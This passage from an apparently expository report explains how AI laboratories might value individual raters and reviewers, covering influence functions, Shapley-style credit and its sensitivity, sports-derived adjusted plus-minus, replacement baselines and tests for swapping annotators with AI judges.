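If two raters give the same labels to the same items, the method could also count the second rater's labels as new evidence, even though ordinary training would gain nothing from them. Tamine and colleagues compared their predictions only with sequentially trained models. In exact sequential training, a second copy of a source moves the model as far again as the first. Laboratories usually pool the copies and train once, which gives the same result as training on one copy.

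### Influence functions

*Influence functions* avoid retraining altogether. They estimate how a trained model's error on a validation set would change if one training example counted for slightly more. For a comparison *d*, the estimate is

influence of *d* = −∇*L*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*d*)

∇*L* is the slope of the validation loss with respect to the model's parameters, and ∇ℓ(*d*) is the slope of the loss on the comparison *d*. *H* describes the curvature of the training loss, which determines how far the parameters would move. A negative influence means the comparison helps, because giving it more weight would lower the validation loss.

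With a single parameter, the formula is simple arithmetic. Suppose the validation loss has a slope of −2, so raising the parameter would reduce it. The loss on the comparison has a slope of −1, so training on the comparison also raises the parameter, and the curvature is 4. The influence is −(−2) × (1/4) × (−1) = −0.5, so the comparison is helpful. A comparison with a slope of +1 would lower the parameter and have an influence of +0.5.

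Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied influence functions to a reward model with eight billion parameters. They compressed the gradient for each comparison from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 comparisons, compression took 11.1 hours, and calculating the influences then took 92 seconds. An earlier method took 28.8 hours.

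Researchers tested whether influence functions could find biased labels by changing some labels in 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF. In one experiment they changed 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers, and in another they changed 4.17% to favour sycophantic answers, which flatter the user or agree too readily. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen altered label as more harmful than a randomly chosen unaltered one, so guessing scores 0.5. Influence functions scored 0.80 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy, compared with about 0.6 for the other scoring methods.

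They also looked for mistakes in the original dataset. People checked the 100 comparisons with the most harmful influence, along with 100 chosen at random:

| Human verdict on the label | Most harmful 100 | Random 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 47 | 13 |
| Right | 38 | 69 |
| Tie | 15 | 18 |

Influence scores are therefore useful for choosing which labels to recheck. They are a poor basis for automatic penalties, because 38 of the 100 most suspicious labels were correct.

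Min and colleagues also simulated two labellers, Alice and Bob, who weighted the same scores for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity differently. Alice, the expert, labelled 432 pairs of answers, and Bob labelled 8,218. Influence scores identified which of Bob's labels helped or hurt a reward model's predictions of Alice's choices, and a program used the scores to adjust Bob's weights. Bob's agreement with Alice rose by 15.8%, and the reward model's accuracy rose by 2.2%. Real labellers may score the same answer's correctness differently, and might not be able to change their habits so precisely.

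A laboratory could score a rater by adding up the influence of all that person's comparisons. This would average out some of the noise in individual scores, but Min and colleagues did not test this method. Removing a rater is a much larger change than slightly reweighting one example, so the total might not match the effect of retraining without that rater.

Evidence from another setting suggests that predicted effects can be a poor match for the actual effects of removing data. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on web text and arithmetic. They used a related method that traces the effect of each block of data through the actual training steps, and checked its predictions by removing blocks and retraining. For a full training run, the predicted and actual effects had a rank correlation of only about 0.2. Over windows of 100 training steps,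 the correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99 for the larger of the two models.

Even accurate scores from these short windows applied only to the run that produced them. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, batch size or training algorithm, the rankings of the same blocks had a correlation between −0.01 and 0.09. If raters' scores varied as much between runs, the scores used to set a bonus after one run would barely predict whose labels would help in the next.

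Patterns across types of data did repeat. Worked examples, for instance, were consistently overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. The model solved none of 200 test problems when all worked examples were removed, compared with 148 when the same amount of random data was removed. This is another reason to measure groups of raters before ranking individuals.

### When the choice of outcome changes the ranking

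An influence score also depends on the validation set. Min and colleagues used concise answers to find labels biased towards length, but the same set could penalise a rater who preferred a long answer because it was better. Diehl and Wilson (2025) argue in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* that, with Shapley values and similar measures, small, reasonable changes to the outcome measure can greatly change who gets credit, and that the mathematics gives no reason to prefer one version.

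The red-team example shows how easily this can happen. Suppose the laboratory decides that one person's testing is too little to support a release, so a team of one counts as having found nothing. The results for every larger team stay the same:

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, teams of one count | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Shapley value, teams of one count as zero | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.67 |
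| Leave-one-out value, either rule | 0 | 0 | 1 |

R moves from last place to first, and R's share of the $400 bonus rises from $100 to $167. The team still found the same four faults, and the rule never affects the full team's result.

Analysts face the same choice when they value training data, because a model trained on only a few examples may be useless or impossible to fit. Diehl and Wilson note that the data-valuation package OpenDataVal ignores groups of fewer than five examples by default. They tried cutoffs of up to a tenth of the dataset and found that, in credit data, the choice could change the typical example's payout by about five times the average payout, and some payouts by up to 15 times the average.

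They also varied whether to report the average squared error or its square root, which always rank models in the same order, and the relative weight given to false alarms and missed cases. Across all their datasets and choices, between 2% and 5% of examples could move in or out of the bottom tenth, so whether a rule that dropped the bottom tenth removed them would depend on these choices. A dishonest analyst could also search the defensible options for one that favoured a particular group, with little extra computation.

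Leave-one-out values avoid part of this problem. They use only the full pool and the pools with one person missing, so the treatment of tiny groups doesn't affect them. Switching between squared error and its square root changes their size but not their order. But they still depend on how heavily different errors are weighted, and they can't be used to divide a bonus between P and Q.

The Banzhaf value averages a person's marginal value equally over all groups, instead of over all joining orders as the Shapley value does. In a pool of 100, more than 99% of groups have between 35 and 65 members, so very small groups barely affect the average. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) compares such measures by how stable their rankings are when the outcome is noisy.

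In *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025) tested Shapley and Banzhaf values by switching the outcome from accuracy to the F1 score, which balances false alarms against missed cases. On eight datasets, the correlation between the two Shapley rankings ranged from 0.95 to −0.47. Banzhaf rankings were steadier on seven of the eight, with correlations from 0.40 to 0.99. Diehl and Wilson found that the Banzhaf value was about as unstable as the Shapley value under their other two choices. Banzhaf values also don't generally add up to the total, so a laboratory would have to rescale them before dividing a bonus.

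Tamine and colleagues accept that rankings can depend on the outcome and propose measuring how much. If an outcome is a weighted average of two criteria, each person's value is the average of their values for those criteria, with the same weights. A laboratory can therefore calculate two values for each rater and see how the ranking changes with the weights. Suppose one rater has a value of 6 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness, and another has 4 and 5. The first ranks higher only if helpfulness has more than 60% of the weight. If the laboratory would never give helpfulness more than 50%, the second rater always ranks higher.

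A laboratory can also choose the outcome before anyone starts work, ideally with the agreement of the people being paid. This makes it harder to pick a formula that favours particular people, but the choice may still be arbitrary. Diehl and Wilson's objection is weaker for confirmed faults than for trained models, because one red-teamer working alone finds a definite number of faults and the laboratory does not have to invent a result. For trained models, a laboratory should calculate the values under several reasonable outcomes and avoid basing pay on differences that disappear when the outcome changes.

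## Adjusted plus-minus: crediting people when only the team's result is visible

A laboratory can measure what one person adds by deleting their labels and recounting the vote, but only when people label items separately. Suppose three reviewers instead discuss a suspicious answer and agree that it contains a fault. Deleting one reviewer's vote would leave the verdict unchanged, even if that reviewer noticed the fault and persuaded the other two. The same problem arises in chained review, where each reviewer has read the previous one's notes, and in team red-teaming, where one person's failed attempt may give a colleague the idea for a successful one. In these cases, the laboratory knows who was on the team and how well the team did, but not who was responsible for the result.

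Sports statisticians have the same problem, and their main solution is *adjusted plus-minus*, a regression that estimates each player's contribution from the results of many differently composed teams. Nobody appears to have published a use of it on AI raters, so applying it to oversight is an adaptation. The closest tests are experiments on work teams. A laboratory that has each rater's separate labels doesn't need the method, since recounting the votes is simpler and less noisy.

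### Raw plus-minus

A basketball player's raw plus-minus is the team's points minus its opponents' points while the player is on the court. If the team scores 30 points in those minutes and concedes 22, the player gets +8. The measure reflects anything that affects the score, such as good defending, even if no other statistic records it.

Adjusted plus-minus also avoids having someone decide who gets credit for each action. *Possession-Level Player Impact in the Pre-Play-by-Play NBA Era* (Jacobs, 2026) describes how employees of the home team used to record the statistics in NBA games. In the 1980s and early 1990s, home teams were credited with about 800 more blocks and 450 more steals per season than visiting teams. Home teams may have played better, but in some games they were credited with more steals than the visitors' mistakes made possible. Reviewers who count their own catches may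 be generous too, so a panel's score should come from an independent audit.

Raw plus-minus is a flawed measure of a player because good teammates raise it. *Lecture 4*, from a university statistics course, calculates it for the 2024–25 NBA season. Shai Gilgeous-Alexander, the league's Most Valuable Player, came first with +888, while LeBron James had −88. Three of Gilgeous-Alexander's Oklahoma City teammates were also in the top ten, including Isaiah Joe, who ranked third despite usually starting on the bench.

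### Adjusting for everyone else on the court

In *Measuring How NBA Players Help Their Teams Win*, Rosenbaum (2004) used a regression to correct for teammates and opponents. He divided games into stretches of play without substitutions, now called stints, of which there were more than 60,000 per season. For each stint, *y* is the number of points by which the home team outscored the visitors, per 100 possessions (a possession is one team's turn with the ball):

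*y* = β₀ + (sum of β for the home players) − (sum of β for the visiting players) + error

β₀ is the home advantage, and each player has one β. Fitting the regression means finding the values that make the total squared error as small as possible. The difference between two players' βs estimates how much the margin would change if one replaced the other and the remaining nine players stayed the same.

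Teams always play with five, so the regression has to compare each player with a reference point rather than with no player at all. Rosenbaum's reference point was a pooled group of players with less than 250 minutes over two seasons, which is close to the idea of replacement level.

Longer stints should count for more, because luck has more influence on the margin in a short one. *Plus-Minus Models*, another set of course notes, therefore weights each stint by its length. An example in *Plus-Minus Player Ratings for Soccer* (Kharrat, López Peña and McHale, 2017) shows the problem with ignoring length. A player's team concedes one goal during his 60 minutes in one match and scores two during his 30 minutes in another. Adding the two goal-difference rates gives him +4.5 goals per 90 minutes, although his team outscored its opponents by only one goal in the 90 minutes he played. For the same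 reason, a batch with 100 audited items should count ten times as much as a batch with 10.

Rosenbaum's ratings were still unreliable. He rated Kevin Garnett 19.3 points per 100 possessions above the average player but called the ratings "quite noisy", and six surprising players in his top 20 had standard errors of 4.3 to 6.3 points. In *Lecture 4*, the same kind of adjustment dropped Gilgeous-Alexander out of the top ten and put Tobias Harris first. The regression estimates hundreds of βs at once from scores that depend heavily on luck, and teammates share the court so often that their effects are hard to separate.

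### The ridge penalty

Sill (2010), in *Improved NBA Adjusted +/- Using Regularization and Out-of-Sample Testing*, reduced the noise with a method called ridge regression, which penalizes large ratings. It minimizes

Σ *p* × (*y* − predicted *y*)² + λ × Σ β²

The first sum covers all stints, and *p* is the number of possessions in the stint. The second sum covers all players, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is a form of shrinkage. If everyone else's β were known, a player with *n* possessions would keep a share *n* / (*n* + λ) of their unpenalized rating. With λ = 2,000, a player with 500 possessions would keep 20% of it, and one with 8,000 would keep 80%.

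To choose λ, Sill tested how well the ratings predicted games that the regression had not used:

1. Divide the games into ten equal groups.
2. Pick a value of λ, fit the regression on nine of the groups, and predict the final margin of each game in the tenth.
3. Repeat this with each group held out in turn, and average the errors.
4. Try other values of λ and keep the one with the smallest average error.

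He then made a final test on games from March and April 2009, which had played no part in choosing λ:

| Method | Typical error in a game's margin |
|---|---|
| Predict the average home advantage every time | 12.58 points |
| No penalty, one season of data | 12.76 points |
| No penalty, three seasons | 12.01 points |
| Ridge penalty, one season | 11.54 points |
| Ridge penalty, three seasons | 11.47 points |

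With one season of data, the unpenalized ratings predicted games worse than using no ratings. The penalty also changed individual rankings a great deal. Steve Blake rose from the 22nd percentile to the 73rd, so a team that cut the bottom quarter of players by unpenalized rating would have cut him, even though the penalized model ranked him in the top third. Even the best version explained only 17% of the variation in margins.

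### From a basketball court to a review panel

Most parts of the regression have a counterpart in oversight:

| Basketball | Oversight |
|---|---|
| Stint | Batch or shift during which the panel stays the same |
| Players on the court | People on the panel |
| Score margin | Audit score, such as the share of planted faults that the panel catches |
| Number of possessions | Number of audited items |
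| Opposing players | Difficulty of the items, or the model that a red team attacks |
| Home advantage | Working conditions, such as the interface or an AI assistant |

The equation becomes

audit score = β₀ + (sum of β for the people on the panel) + (effect of the batch's difficulty) + error

Unlike a basketball analyst, a laboratory can vary the size of its panels. This lets it estimate the effect of adding a person to a panel, as well as the effect of replacing one person with another.

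### Four reviewers working in pairs

Suppose that four reviewers work in pairs, and an auditor scores each shift:

| Pair | Score | Number of shifts |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | 50 | 3 |
| B and C | 50 | 3 |
| A and B | 70 | 1 |
| C and D | 30 | 1 |

Assume that each score is the sum of two individual contributions, with no noise. Contributions of 40 for A, 30 for B, 20 for C and 10 for D would produce exactly these scores. So would 30 for A, 40 for B, 10 for C and 20 for D. The laboratory can tell that A contributes 20 more than C, and B 20 more than D, but it cannot tell whether A contributes more than B. Every pair contains one of A and C and one of B and D, so raising the contributions of A and C and lowering those of B and D by the same amount leaves every score unchanged, however many times the same pairings are repeated.

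One shift with a new pairing is enough. If A and C work together and score 60, only the first set of contributions fits:

| Reviewer | Average score of own shifts | Average contribution of partners | Own contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 56 | 16 | 40 |
| B | 55 | 25 | 30 |
| C | 48 | 28 | 20 |
| D | 45 | 35 | 10 |

Each person's contribution equals the average score of their shifts minus the average contribution of their partners. *Plus-Minus Models* explains that the same relationship holds in larger regressions without a penalty. A's raw average is only one point higher than B's, although the real gap is ten points. The raw gap is smaller because A spent three of five shifts with D, the weakest partner, while B spent one of four with A, the strongest.

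These contributions assume that a shift with nobody working would score zero. If an AI checker would score 20 by itself, each person's contribution would be 10 points lower. The differences between people, and therefore their ranking, would stay the same.

Real audit scores also vary by chance, and here the comparison between A and B depends entirely on one shift. If A and C had scored 40 instead of 60, the regression would have put B ten points ahead of A. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points per shift, the estimated difference between A and B has a standard error of 11.4 points, which is larger than the difference itself. A schedule that used all six possible pairs equally often would need about half as many shifts for the same precision.

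A ridge penalty always produces an answer, which can hide this problem. On the original eight shifts, a very small penalty would put both A and B 10 points above average and both C and D 10 points below. The tie between A and B comes entirely from the penalty, so it is not evidence that they are equally good. Before using any ratings, a laboratory should check whether its schedule makes it possible to distinguish between the people it wants to compare.

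### People who usually work together

If two people always appear together, ridge regression gives them identical ratings. Kharrat and colleagues consider this desirable for pairs of soccer defenders who play every minute together. Equal ratings, like Shapley values, may be useful for dividing a bonus but not for deciding which of two reviewers to keep.

People who are almost always together can get very different ratings for little reason. *Hypergraph adjusted plus-minus* (Josephs and Upton, 2024) gives an example with five players in teams of three. Player A always plays with B, and B plays without A for only one minute, in which their team loses by two points. An unpenalized regression gives A +2 and B 0. If the team had tied that minute by scoring one more basket, the regression would have given A 0 and B +2.

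With a ridge penalty, A gets 1.64 and B gets 0.35. These estimates are less extreme, but Terner and Franks (2020), in *Modeling Player and Team Performance in Basketball*, warn that the ratings of players who often share the court depend on the exact penalty. A laboratory can test for this by fitting the regression with several reasonable penalties. If two reviewers swap ranks when the penalty changes, the laboratory can fix this by scheduling them apart more often.

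### Changes over time and hand-picked panels

Using more months of data reduces noise but assumes that people's contributions stay the same. Jacobs notes that this assumption can fail for players who improve or decline quickly. Sill chose how much weight to give old data by testing on held-out games. His best model with a penalty gave games from the previous season a quarter of the weight of current ones. A laboratory could choose the weight for older shifts the same way, though it would probably want to discount them over weeks or months, because instructions and target models can change that quickly.

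Such changes can also credit the wrong person. Suppose B joins the panels in the week the laboratory clarifies its instructions, and every panel's score rises by five points. B's estimate will probably include some of that rise. Adding a separate term for each week solves this by comparing panels only with others from the same week, but this requires several panels each week.

Giving the best reviewers the hardest batches also biases the estimates of their contributions, as it does individual accuracy scores, unless the regression includes a measure of difficulty. *From Metrics to Decisions in NBA Analytics* (2026) lists selective playing time among the main difficulties with adjusted plus-minus. A laboratory can choose which reviewers work together at random for some of its shifts, which coaches won't do with their line-ups.

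### When contributions don't add up

The regression assumes that a person adds the same amount to every team. In *Measuring individual worker output in a complementary team setting*, Ghimire, Ehrlich and Sanders (2020) tested this on six NBA seasons, using ESPN's version of regularized adjusted plus-minus. Comparing the same players in different seasons, they found that a player's rating rose by 0.17 points when the average rating of the player's teammates rose by one point. The ratings therefore don't measure only a player's own contribution.

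A second analysis, which predicted teammates' quality from their ratings in the previous season, estimated the rise at 0.66 points. It did not compare players with themselves, so the higher figure may partly reflect good players joining good teams. Either way, a rating earned in one team may not carry over fully to another. The ratings are therefore safer for rewarding past work with a particular set of colleagues than for predicting how someone will perform on a new panel.

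In fault finding, a person usually adds less when their colleagues are good, because the colleagues catch many of the same faults. Suppose A catches 50% of faults and B independently catches 40%. Together they miss 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%, so they catch 70%. Adding their catch rates would predict 90%.

Since independent miss rates multiply, their logarithms add:

log(0.30) = log(0.50) + log(0.60)

A laboratory should therefore use the logarithm of the panel's miss rate as the outcome in the regression. Suppose C misses 80% of faults. C catches 20% when working alone but adds only 6 points when joining A and B, whose miss rate falls from 30% to 24%. On the log scale C's contribution is the same in both cases, because C always multiplies the miss rate by 0.8. Once the laboratory has estimated that figure, it can calculate how much C would add to any panel.

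An empty panel also has a meaningful value on the log scale. It misses every fault, so its miss rate is 1 and the logarithm is 0. If an AI checker examines every batch too, β₀ is the logarithm of the checker's miss rate.

A panel that catches every planted fault has a miss rate of zero, which has no logarithm, and leaving out those shifts would underrate the best panels. The laboratory can avoid this by modelling the number of missed faults directly, with the product of the individual miss rates as the probability of missing each fault. The penalty should pull each person's estimated miss rate toward the average reviewer's, because shrinking a newcomer's contribution toward zero would assume that they catch nothing.

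*Estimating Player Contribution in Hockey with Regularized Logistic Regression* (2012) already added effects on a transformed scale, using log-odds for hockey, where goals are rare. For reviewers, the log miss rate has the advantage that when misses are independent, their probabilities multiply, so their logs add.

However, reviewers often miss the same difficult faults, so their misses may not be independent. Suppose half the faults are easy and half are hard. A misses 20% of the easy ones and 80% of the hard ones, and B misses 30% and 90%. Their overall miss rates are still 50% and 60%, but together they miss 6% of the easy faults and 72% of the hard ones. That is 39% overall, instead of the 30% expected if their misses were independent. Fitting the regression separately for easy and hard faults would correct this, as long as misses are independent within each group.

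Some people may also work especially well or badly together. Josephs and Upton describe a version of the regression with an extra term for every pair. Five players form 10 pairs, but 30 reviewers would form 435, most of which would seldom share a shift. A laboratory could reasonably add terms only for a few pairs that it has a reason to ask about.

### People with few shifts

Occasional reviewers create a different problem. Estimating a separate contribution for each one adds noise, but if the laboratory leaves them out of the regression, a panel of two regulars and a newcomer looks like a panel of two. Watts, Pipping-Gamón and Wyner (2026), in *Dummy RAPM*, tested a compromise on 16 NBA seasons. They gave no individual rating to players who averaged less than about 10 minutes per appearance, but recorded how many of these players each team had on the court. They fitted the ratings on games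 up to February and used them to predict games in March and April:

| Treatment of low-minute players | Typical error in a game's margin |
|---|---|
| Left out | 12.897 points |
| Rated individually | 12.882 points |
| Counted but not rated | 12.856 points |

Counting the players was better than leaving them out in 13 of the 16 seasons, although the average improvement was only 0.3%. The improvement over rating everyone individually was even smaller and could be due to chance (p = 0.06). A laboratory could therefore count its occasional reviewers or keep them all in a ridge regression, since either is probably better than leaving them out.

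Individual test scores can also help when someone has worked few shifts. Rosenbaum used statistics such as rebounds and steals to predict each player's adjusted plus-minus, then averaged the prediction with the player's actual rating. He gave noisier ratings less weight, keeping the weight between 10% and 90%. A laboratory could do the same with accuracy on gold items. A new reviewer's estimated contribution would start at the value their test score predicts and gradually move toward their results on panels.

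### Experiments with randomly assigned teams

Weidmann and Deming (2021), in *Team Players*, tested whether individuals contribute to the performance of work teams and whether random assignment can reveal those contributions. They first tested people separately on memory, pattern recognition and finding the maximum of an unknown function. They then randomly assigned each person to up to four different teams of three, which did similar tasks. The final sample had 255 people and 343 teams. Random assignment tended to average out differences between teammates.

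A person one standard deviation above average raised the team's score by 0.24 standard deviations. This fell to 0.13 after adjusting for how well each team member did the tasks when working alone. The larger figure is more relevant to a laboratory deciding whom to keep, because it includes everything a person brings to the team. The smaller one suggests that people contribute something useful that individual tests miss. Weidmann and Deming found some evidence that good team players make their teammates try harder, which deleting a person's labels could not reveal.

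The estimates for individuals were much less certain. When Weidmann and Deming used them to predict how teams would do at a new code-breaking task, teams with higher average ratings did somewhat better, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19). Each person had worked in only four teams. If each team produced one score, and people differed as much as in this experiment, shrinkage would leave only about 20% of a person's estimate after four teams and about 50% after 16.

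In *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?*, Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2025) used a similar design to measure team managers. They recruited 555 participants and assigned each manager at random to four teams of three. A manager one standard deviation better than average raised the team's performance by 0.22 standard deviations, after allowing for everyone's skill at the tasks. In half of the groups, the people who most wanted to manage got the job, and their teams did 0.1 standard deviations worse than teams with randomly chosen managers. If the same is true of review panels, a laboratory should choose panel leaders by trying people out instead of asking for volunteers.

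Among 73 participants with LinkedIn data, those who scored one standard deviation higher as managers had also received 0.16 more promotions per year outside the experiment, where the average was 0.25 per year. But the tasks in both experiments were puzzles and short production exercises, and none of the teams reviewed AI outputs.

A laboratory could run this kind of experiment on its own panels. Suppose 30 reviewers work in randomly drawn panels of three, and each shift contains 25 planted faults. If a panel catches about 70% of them, chance alone gives its score a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, so 10 is a reasonable guess with other variation included. An 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two reviewers would require about 67 shifts per person, or roughly three months at one shift per working day. A two-point difference would require about 420 shifts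 per person.

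## Setting the baseline: the next person or an AI judge

When a laboratory drops a rater, it usually hires someone else, reassigns a colleague or has a language model label the items. The laboratory therefore loses only the difference between the rater's contribution and the replacement's, which may be much smaller than the rater's marginal value. Baseball analysts have compared players with their likely substitutes since at least 1992, according to Baseball-Reference's *WAR Comparison Chart*. They call the substitute's performance *replacement level*.

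### Why sport doesn't use the average

A team that loses a star usually can't replace him with an average player, because average players are rare and expensive. Baseball-Reference's *WAR Explained* adds that a comparison with the average hides the value of steady work. An exactly average pitcher scores zero whether he pitches 50 innings or 200, although a team would pay much more for 200. Likewise, an average rater would score zero whether they labeled 500 items or 2,000, although 2,000 labels are worth much more.

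Wins above replacement (WAR) starts from runs, the points of baseball:

runs above replacement = (player's runs − average player's runs) + (average player's runs − replacement's runs)

FanGraphs' *What is WAR?* counts the player's runs from batting, baserunning and fielding, with adjustments for position and league. Analysts then divide the total by about ten, the number of runs that typically produce one extra win. Baseball-Reference sets replacement level so that a team of replacements would win 48 of its 162 games.

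Adam Dunn's baseball statistics show how much the baseline matters. In Baseball-Reference's 2012 figures, his batting from 2001 to 2011 was worth 200 runs more than an average player's, but his baserunning, fielding and undemanding positions were together worth 241 runs less, so he was 41 runs worse than average. A replacement would have been 181 runs worse than average over the same playing time, so Dunn was 140 runs, or 12.9 wins, above replacement. An earlier version of the calculation had given him 24.0 wins, mainly because it used a more favourable estimate of his fielding. Baseball-Reference warns that a gap of less than one or two wins in a season is not conclusive.

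Analysts disagree about which baseline to use. SABR's *Baseball Player Won-Lost Records* uses the average, on the grounds that it can be measured, while replacement level is more theoretical. *openWAR* (2013) uses replacement level and derives it from the size of the league. Thirty teams with 25 active players each make 750, and anyone else who plays counts as a replacement. The method then gives each player a "shadow", the replacements' average performance multiplied by that player's playing time.

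*nflWAR* (Yurko, Ventura and Horowitz, 2019) sets a separate replacement level for each position and role in American football. A running back who often catches passes but rarely carries the ball can be at replacement level as a runner but not as a receiver. A laboratory likewise needs a separate baseline for each kind of work, since the next available lawyer and the next available physicist may differ greatly in quality and price. Yurko and colleagues also simulated 1,000 seasons by resampling whole stretches of play, and the running back Alvin Kamara finished ahead of his rival Kareem Hunt in 71% of them. A laboratory could resample batches of items and report how often a rater comes out above replacement.

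### Value above replacement for an overseer

Let *S* be the rest of the pool, *i* the overseer and *r* the replacement. Then

value above replacement = *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S* with *r*)

This equals the overseer's marginal value minus the replacement's. In the three-seat example from the first section, E adds 9.6 points to a panel of A and B, and D adds 3.2, so E is worth 6.4 points if D is next in line. Other replacements give other answers. The accuracies below are illustrative:

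| Who would take E's seat | Own accuracy | Panel accuracy | E's value above replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 80% | 9.6 points |
| New recruit | 70% | 86.4% | 3.2 points |
| Typical pool member | 75% | 88% | 1.6 points |
| AI judge with independent errors | 85% | 91.2% | −1.6 points |
| AI judge that always gives A's answer | 80% | 80% | 9.6 points |

A new recruit is usually the right baseline for deciding whom to keep. One recruit's score on 20 gold items has a standard error of about 10 points. Averaging the scores of 50 recruits who answer 20 items each reduces the standard error to about 1.4 points, ignoring differences between recruits. The laboratory should also count the cost of hiring and training, and allow for recruits improving with practice.

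A typical pool member is the right baseline when existing raters have spare hours, but a poor one for deciding whom to dismiss. With the accuracies above, a rater who is right 72% of the time is below average, yet replacing them with a recruit would make the panel worse.

An AI judge is the right baseline wherever the laboratory would accept its labels. Many laboratories already have AI labels for their items, so they can measure this baseline without hiring anyone. For a red-teamer, the equivalent baseline is an automated attack program.

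### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure for deciding whether a language model can replace human annotators when nobody has trusted answers. They recommend at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items that they all label. The test has five steps:

1. **Leave one person out.** On each item, compare that person's label, and the model's, with the labels of the remaining annotators. For categories, the score is the share of remaining annotators who gave the same label.
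2. **Count who comes closer.** Let ρ*f* be the share of items on which the model scores at least as well as the person, and ρ*h* the share on which the person scores at least as well as the model. A tie counts towards both.
3. **Apply a cost allowance.** Test whether ρ*f* is greater than ρ*h* − ε. The allowance ε reflects how much cheaper the model is. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
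4. **Correct for repeated testing.** Repeat the first three steps for every annotator, then apply the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which keeps the expected share of false wins among all declared wins to 5%.
5. **Calculate the winning rate.** This is the share of annotators whom the model beats. The model passes if the rate is at least 0.5.

Suppose that, on 100 items, the model comes closer than one annotator on 15, the annotator comes closer on 20, and they tie on 65. Then ρ*f* is 0.80 and ρ*h* is 0.85, a difference of 0.05 with a standard error of about 0.059. With the crowd-worker allowance of 0.1, the p-value is about 0.20, so the model doesn't win. With the expert allowance of 0.2, the p-value is about 0.0065.

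For three annotators, the correction sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027 respectively. It finds the largest p-value below its threshold and counts that one and any smaller ones as wins. If the three p-values were 0.0065, 0.015 and 0.20, the model would win twice and pass with a winning rate of 0.67.

The allowance can hide a loss of quality. With enough items, a model could still win if it came closer than an expert on 10% of them and was further away on 25%. A laboratory that knows its prices should therefore report the difference between ρ*h* and ρ*f* and weigh the savings separately.

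Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. With some form of prompting, at least one model passed on nine of them. The exception was MT-Bench, where experts compare two chatbot conversations. Of the ten tasks, this is the closest to ordinary preference rating. Results also varied within a task. Every model that could process images passed when judging the colour of skin lesions, but these models struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

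A model can also pass because the human annotators do poor work. Calderon and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report how well the annotators agree, and to use a smaller allowance when agreement is low. They also describe a version for a single trusted expert, which compares how well the model and newly recruited annotators match that expert. It suits a laboratory choosing between a recruit and an AI judge.

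### When raters don't share items

Large rating projects seldom have the same few people label every item. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, remove this requirement by swapping one label per item instead of replacing one person throughout. The test doesn't use annotators' identities at all, but it needs at least three human labels on each item. It repeats the following steps, 300 times in their experiments:

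1. Draw a random sample of items, allowing repeats, and draw three human labels for each.
2. Make a second version of the panel by replacing one of the three labels with the model's.
3. Calculate the agreement in each version, using Krippendorff's alpha.
4. Subtract the human panel's agreement from the mixed panel's, and add an allowance of 0.1 × (1 − human agreement).

The model passes if the result is above zero in at least about 95% of the repetitions. It has less room for error on tasks where people agree closely. The allowance is 0.04 when people's agreement is 0.60, but only 0.01 when it is 0.90.

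Omar and colleagues checked the test on simulated data with known answers. With 200 items, it accepted 98% of models that were more accurate than the simulated people and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. With 100 items, it still accepted 88% of the more accurate models. Their test accepted more of these models than the Alternative Annotator Test did at any given rate of false acceptances.

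They then tried 18 models on 20 real datasets, 11 of which did not meet the older test's requirements. With a prompt that had the model reason before answering, 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs (35%) passed. Choosing the best prompt for each pair raised this to 95 (47%), although trying several prompts also gives a model more chances to pass by luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt, and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17.

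Results depended heavily on the task. Every model passed the test on restaurant reviews, but none passed it on a dataset about loneliness, where agreement among people was 0.90 and the best mixed panel reached 0.61. On MultiPref, the preference dataset with 227 raters, replacing one person with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised agreement from 0.28 to 0.33, while replacing one person with GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to 0.24.

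A model that passes the test for the whole pool of raters may still agree poorly with some of them. Four models passed on a dataset of conversations that people had rated for safety. When Omar and colleagues ran the test separately for 13 demographic groups, only one model passed in every group, and the other three failed in the Latinx group.

### Agreement with people is not accuracy

Both tests measure how well a model agrees with people, so a model can fail them by being right where people are wrong. Suppose people are right on 95% of ordinary items, which make up four fifths of the set, but on only 20% of the rest because of a confusing instruction. Their overall accuracy is 80%. Judge X has the same accuracy as people on both kinds of item, while judge Y interprets the instruction correctly and is right on 95% of all items. If errors are otherwise independent, two people agree on 86%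 of items. X also agrees with a person on 86%, but Y on only 77%.

If the two possible answers were equally common, replacing one of three human raters with Y would lower Krippendorff's alpha from 0.72 to 0.60. The AltRA-Test would allow a loss of only 0.028, so Y would fail despite being 15 points more accurate than the people it was replacing. X would match human agreement exactly and would pass with enough items.

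Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical labels, a model that always predicts the annotators' majority vote gets a perfect score on their measure for comparing models. But adding that model's vote to the same panel would never overturn a majority, so a model that is a perfect substitute for one annotator can add nothing as an extra member.

Agreement can still be a good guide when people are usually right. In one of Omar and colleagues' datasets, a set of small photographs with trusted labels, the average person matched those labels 94% of the time. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. But a laboratory that has expert-checked labels should use them directly, by comparing the panel's accuracy when the person fills the seat with its accuracy when the AI judge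 does.

### Giving one AI judge two seats

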